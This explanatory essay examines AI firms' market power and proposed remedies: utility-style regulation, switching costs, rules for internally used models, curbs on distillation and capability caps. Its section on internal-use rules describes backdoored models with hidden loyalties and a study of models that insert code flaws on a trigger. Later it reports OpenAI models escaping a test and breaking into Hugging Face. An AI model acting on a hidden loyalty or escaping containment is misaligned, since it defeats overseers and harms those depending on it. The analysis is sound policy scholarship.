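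| State attorneys general | Months | OpenAI's structure and board | The public that a charity should benefit |
| Competition authorities | Usually years | Mergers, contracts and distribution | Consumers |
| Suppliers | Months, when a firm needs more capacity or their consent | Compute and the terms of growth | Their own shareholders |
| Investors | Days on the stock market; months for new funding | Capital and, if they have votes, the board | Shareholders |
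| Employees | Five days at OpenAI in 2023 | Research, including on private models | Employees |
| Local voters | One election, then years of construction | New data centres | Nearby residents |

Users act more slowly than a determined government, but they are harder to silence and can leave without anyone's permission. However, they lose leverage over a firm that keeps its best model private. Governments, suppliers and employees can still check the firm's use of such a model if they know about it. A government could order an inspection, a cloud company could notice an unusual amount of computing, and an employee could report what the model does.

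Of all these groups, the attorneys general came closest to holding a firm accountable to the public. They heard its reasons, had the authority to refuse, and secured terms they could enforce. Most of the others either act on their own behalf or, like the Commerce Department in June, can act before anyone has tested their reasons. Courts can correct a government that abuses its power, as Lin did, but they work slowly. Nine months after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic is still waiting to learn whether one of his two designations will stand.

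## Which remedies have been proposed, and what would each cost?

State attorneys general could bind OpenAI because it began as a charity, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic under laws written against sabotage. Lawmakers designed neither power for AI firms. Scholars, officials and the firms themselves have since proposed rules specifically for them. Some would help rivals and customers challenge the leading firms, while others would deliberately slow competition among those firms, so no government could sensibly adopt every proposal.

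### Treating AI firms as utilities

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose a broad programme in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Part of it comes from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which governments have long applied to railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. Traditionally, a utility regulator accepts that one firm will serve the market and controls its prices and quality, so that the public doesn't pay for duplicate infrastructure, such as a second set of railway tracks, or for monopoly profits.

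Narechania and Sitaraman would also separate the industry's layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The law might, for example, forbid a company that rents out data centres from selling its own models. In 1906 Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival mine's. Separation would end the conflict of interest Anthropic faces with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and sell competing models.

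Strict separation could also prevent useful competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google, which makes models, became a challenger to Nvidia by designing its own chips. A strict separation rule would have stopped Google from doing this. If the rule also covered ownership, it would have blocked the cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, which the FTC put at more than $20 billion.

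Under the programme, governments could also pay for new competitors or run a public option, a state service that people can use in place of a private one. They could also require cooperative governance, under which an AI firm's profits go to its users rather than to "distant shareholders". The case for acting soon is that once a firm has consolidated its market, it will have more money and more reason to fight regulation.

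### Why some market power may be worth keeping

Goldstein and Salib think the best response to market power in AI, should it appear, may be to do nothing for now. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. In Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), a firm pays for research in the hope of earning monopoly profits until the next innovator displaces it. Leaving out interest and the risk of failure, the research is worth paying for if

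*mT* > *R*,

where *R* is its cost, *m* is the extra profit each month from having the best product, and *T* is the number of months the lead lasts. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month for six months. The firm ends up $1 billion ahead. If a regulator halved its monthly profit, the firm would earn only $3 billion and would not start. A rival that copied the model in three months would have the same effect.

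In the 1992 model, more market power leads to more research. A 2005 study by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues supports a middle course. It found that innovation among British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, but a firm that has fallen behind gains less from catching up if fierce competition will erode its profits anyway. Goldstein and Salib describe a "sweet spot" between too little competition and too much, and suggest that AI may be near it, with about four firms at the frontier and followers a few months behind.

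Nobody has measured where that point lies for AI, so the argument shows only that intervention could do harm. The argument also depends on followers catching up, which is harder if the leader does not sell its best model. In that case, Goldstein and Salib's reasons for waiting would be much weaker.

Their objection to utility regulation applies whether or not the sweet spot can be found. A regulator has to define good service, either by setting standards or by asking firms to bid for the right to meet a specification. This is feasible for electricity because everyone agrees what customers need. In AI, even leading experts disagree about which methods will work, so a specification would commit the whole market to one guess. Regulation can also outlast the monopoly that justified it. Lorries began to compete seriously with American railways in the 1920s, but Congress kept most controls on railway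 prices until 1980.

Goldstein and Salib are less hostile to a public option, but they doubt it would achieve much. A state laboratory would have to compete with everyone else for engineers and chips, and Meta had reportedly offered individual engineers $100 million. Matching OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 would cost about $50 billion a year. They do support a state laboratory with a specific goal the market neglects.

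A public model that stayed some months behind the frontier would be far cheaper, since MiniMax spent only $141 million on research and development compute in the year or so before it listed its shares. A public model could guarantee access for schools and public agencies, but it would not restrain the leading firms in work that only the best models can do.

Goldstein and Salib observe that frontier firms put all their profits and much of their investors' money back into research, so the firms would have to cut that research to share profits with users. Goldstein and Salib would instead use ordinary taxes and regulation to spread the gains.

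### Making it cheaper to switch

Governments could make it easier for customers to switch providers and for rivals to enter, without regulating prices. Economists call this keeping a market contestable. The OECD recommends systems that work together (interoperability), wider access to data, compute and skills, and close scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships that could lock customers in. Brookings makes a similar case and notes that firms control the interfaces through which other software reaches their models. When OpenAI changed the interface to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

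Interoperability would let a company move its instructions, permissions and records from one supplier's agents to another's without rebuilding them. In the earlier example, a company needed 16 months to recover the $400,000 cost of moving to a cheaper rival. If common standards cut that cost to $100,000, it would need only four months. Its current supplier would then have to take the threat of its leaving seriously, even without price regulation.

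The OECD warns that standards can create network effects that favour a few companies, particularly early leaders. A standard way into many companies' systems also makes things easier for attackers. Even with a standard, companies would have to test a new agent before trusting it with their work.

Cloud contracts are simpler to regulate, because moving data and programs between clouds is an established service with known costs. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, bars cloud providers from charging customers to switch. Large customers will still lose discounts when they divide their spending between providers.

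### Remedies that do not depend on one forecast

Whether a remedy helps depends partly on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the market and what they would mean for Europe. The futures differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of entry | Who does well |
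|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Developers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with openings for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Firms with unusual data and close ties to one industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier laboratories and the largest technology companies |

Generic AI resembles the market for an off-patent medicine. In Brent Crude AI, firms' products are interchangeable, as with oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the frontier labs' current valuations. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios.

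Price controls on models would be useful mainly in the Big AI scenario. In Generic AI, competition would already keep prices low, and in Brent Crude AI, the regulator would be controlling the wrong companies. Gahntz looks for measures that would help in all or most of the scenarios and names interoperability, easier switching between clouds, strategic public procurement, and structural conditions on public spending on AI. These would remain useful even where models become cheap, because infrastructure would still be concentrated.

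Governments are large customers, so they can use procurement to encourage competition. An agency can require software that runs with several models, which gives smaller suppliers a chance and keeps the agency from depending on one firm. The agency may have to pay more or accept a weaker product at first. Governments can also use this buying power for other ends, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons.

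One remedy is to attach conditions to public spending on AI. The European Union is helping to pay for very large data centres and for groups of companies to build models. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue that such spending leaves the incentives in a captured market unchanged. Their examples are Hugging Face, a platform for open models, which Nvidia bought, and the German translation company DeepL, which became a partner of Amazon's cloud business. Public money can help a European company grow until an American one buys it or becomes its indispensable supplier. To guard against this, a condition could require the company to keep its products compatible with other clouds, or limit who may buy it. Such terms would also make the company less attractive to private investors, who often expect to recover their money through a sale.

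### Rules for models that firms use themselves

None of these measures applies to a model that a firm does not sell. Cotra, who worries that a leading firm could become more powerful than a government, considered trying to keep several companies at the same level. She found that this conflicts with safety, because firms in a tighter race have less time to make sure their models stay under control. It would also be hard to arrange. She proposes two rules instead, with a third party to check that firms comply.

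One proposed remedy would require a firm to offer for sale any model it uses internally. Other companies could then use the model to defend themselves or speed up their own research, and the firm could no longer build a lead by keeping the model to itself.

Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Mythos Preview to anyone, so attackers could have bought it at the same time as the companies that were repairing their software. A regulator could allow a delay for repairs or sales only to approved buyers, but any delay leaves the firm with a private lead. If testing took two months while the firm's models were doubling in capability every month, its staff would be using a model four times as capable as the one on sale. The regulator could prevent this by banning internal use during the tests, but that would slow research.

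High prices could also defeat the rule. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in November, and few outsiders could afford that much. A firm could technically comply while charging even more, or while reserving nearly all the chips for itself. The rule would therefore need terms on price and capacity, which would bring back some of the utility regulation that Goldstein and Salib oppose.

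Cotra's second rule would require firms to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to adopt internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. A government whose army or police depended on a model secretly loyal to the firm that made it would be like one staffed by foreign double agents.

Laws are often vague, and different countries' laws conflict, so someone has to decide what obeying the law requires. A reader of Cotra's essay thought it more likely that the executive branch would take control of the companies and of what their models are trained to value. A model that followed only the law would give little protection against a government that could change or reinterpret the law. Cotra's rule, if read strictly, might also prevent a firm from being more cautious than the law requires. The Pentagon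 demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic's limits mattered because they went further than the law. Cotra's rule could allow such limits if firms had to publish them, since her concern is secret control.

The inspector's job would be difficult under either rule. Questioning the finished model is not enough to find a hidden loyalty. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. An inspector would need training records and a list of who could change the training. METR got deep access at Anthropic but could not stop the company from redacting METR's report. A third party with legal duties would need the right to report what it found, at least to a court or regulator.

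### Openness and misuse

Konwinski wants to reduce the leading AI firms' power by giving scientists outside them the means to work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons that would use public money, philanthropy and company contributions to supply universities with compute, engineers and access to the best models. He thinks its smaller budget might push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook.

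Konwinski accepts that more capable systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He argues that safety depends on finding errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge mistakes openly. The comparison fits research on models better than their release, because a developer cannot recall a model's parameters once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas an airline can ground an aircraft after engineers find a fault.

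A commons could keep some of its models private, however. It could give vetted scientists access to a dangerous model, publish their findings, and release the parameters of only those models that passed tests for misuse. Someone would still decide which scientists to admit and which models to release, but these gatekeepers could answer to a wider public than a company's managers do.

Reducing dependence on foreign suppliers gives governments another reason, besides research, to support open-weight models. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026) accepts that closed models lead on the most demanding tests but favours open ones because Europe lacks the concentrated compute and large user bases that the leading closed models require. A government without these resources may be better off with a slightly weaker model that it can run itself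 than with a stronger one that a foreign company or government can switch off.

### Should governments restrict distillation?

Support for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with American policy on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and US officials accuse their makers of distilling American models. By July 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that do this, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Existing laws are poorly suited to stopping distillation, because American prosecutors can seldom reach people abroad under the computer fraud law, and a firm suing over trade secrets would struggle to show which answers gave a rival which ability.

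Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that month widened the argument to include whether Americans should use Chinese models at all. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved debate into a single news cycle. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill, under which the standards agency NIST would write guidance on distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor argued distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

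In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The report compared the models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee wants penalties for illicit extraction, better records of where Chinese models are running, and a competitive American alternative.

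The executive branch has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor added companies to the Entity List in response to the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The list restricts what American companies may sell to the organisations named on it. Washington was relying on bans in government procurement, support for American open-weight models and the firms' own technical defences. Anthropic, for example, had begun to stop Claude's users from altering the record of a conversation, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. This restriction also hinders developers who edit those records for legitimate reasons.

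The economic case for restricting distillation is that it shortens *T*, the time a firm has to earn back its research costs. If *T* fell from six months to three in the earlier example, nobody would develop the $5 billion model. The security case is that a student model may gain its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, also argues that slowing foreign companies would give American ones more time to develop AI safely.

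But delaying followers by restricting distillation would also protect the leaders from cheaper competitors. If distillation explains most of the followers' speed, restricting it would lengthen the leaders' advantage considerably, and customers would wait longer for prices to fall. If it explains little, restrictions would have little effect on prices, security or investment. The firms asking for protection would also gain from weaker competition. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter export controls and cited distillation as a reason.

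A ban on using the finished models would harm competition more than a ban on copying. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was much further behind the closed frontier at release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If American customers had to rely on Ergo, their threat to leave Anthropic or OpenAI would be much weaker. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's investors and main suppliers. The committee's proposal for an American alternative could reduce the harm to competition, but only if the alternative existed before the restrictions began.

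The wording of a law would matter just as much, because Congress would have to separate theft from legitimate uses. Universities distil models for research, and companies do it to shrink their own. Fraudulent accounts and disguised resellers are relatively easy to define. But if the law required the developer's permission, a leading firm could write a ban on competition into its terms of service and have the government enforce it, even against an American start-up that paid for every answer.

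Even a well-written law might not work, because companies can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The law could also prompt retaliation. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

### Could an agreement to slow down protect the leaders?

Firms might also agree to limit how capable frontier models may become. The idea gained support in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported in October that such limits were a main topic at The Curve, a Berkeley conference of AI executives, officials and campaigners.

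On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get. A firm would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that shared rules are meant to keep cautious firms from falling behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A firm that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason not to pause, even if every firm would prefer a slower pace.

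OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

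Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that each laboratory tests its models on its own private code, so the scores cannot be compared. A limit on this score would also not restrict the growth of reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a firm that broke it.

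Critics say a slowdown could consolidate the leading laboratories' power just as others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). The effect would depend on how the slowdown was designed. A fixed limit that applied equally to everyone should help followers, because the model they were trying to match would stop improving. If training methods kept improving at their recent pace, a model that good would cost an eighth as much to train after two years. Several firms could then offer one, and the leaders would have to compete on price and reliability.

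A freeze on large training runs would instead favor the leaders, who could go on selling their existing models while followers could not train their own. Limits that rise with proof of safety could also favor large firms, though less, because the proof may be expensive. If it cost $200 million, it would add 0.4 percent to OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 but exceed MiniMax's entire compute spending of $141 million. A government could pay for small firms' tests or accept simpler evidence for models well below the frontier. But exempting a small firm whose model was as dangerous as a large firm's would defeat the purpose of the limits.

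The agreement would also bring the leading firms together to discuss how good their products should be, which competition law normally discourages. They could use these meetings to delay improvements that were safe but expensive. A public authority would reduce that danger if it set the limits after hearing from rivals and independent experts, though it would rely on the firms for much of its information. The limits would also need to cover models that firms use internally. Otherwise each firm could stop at the agreed level in public and keep improving its models in private, where neither customers nor trailing firms could catch up.

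Altman has asked for government involvement and told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Unless China took part, limits on American firms would not hold back frontier AI worldwide for long. At the present lag, Chinese companies would reach the American limit in about four months. They would probably take longer to pass it, because they would have no stronger American model to learn from.
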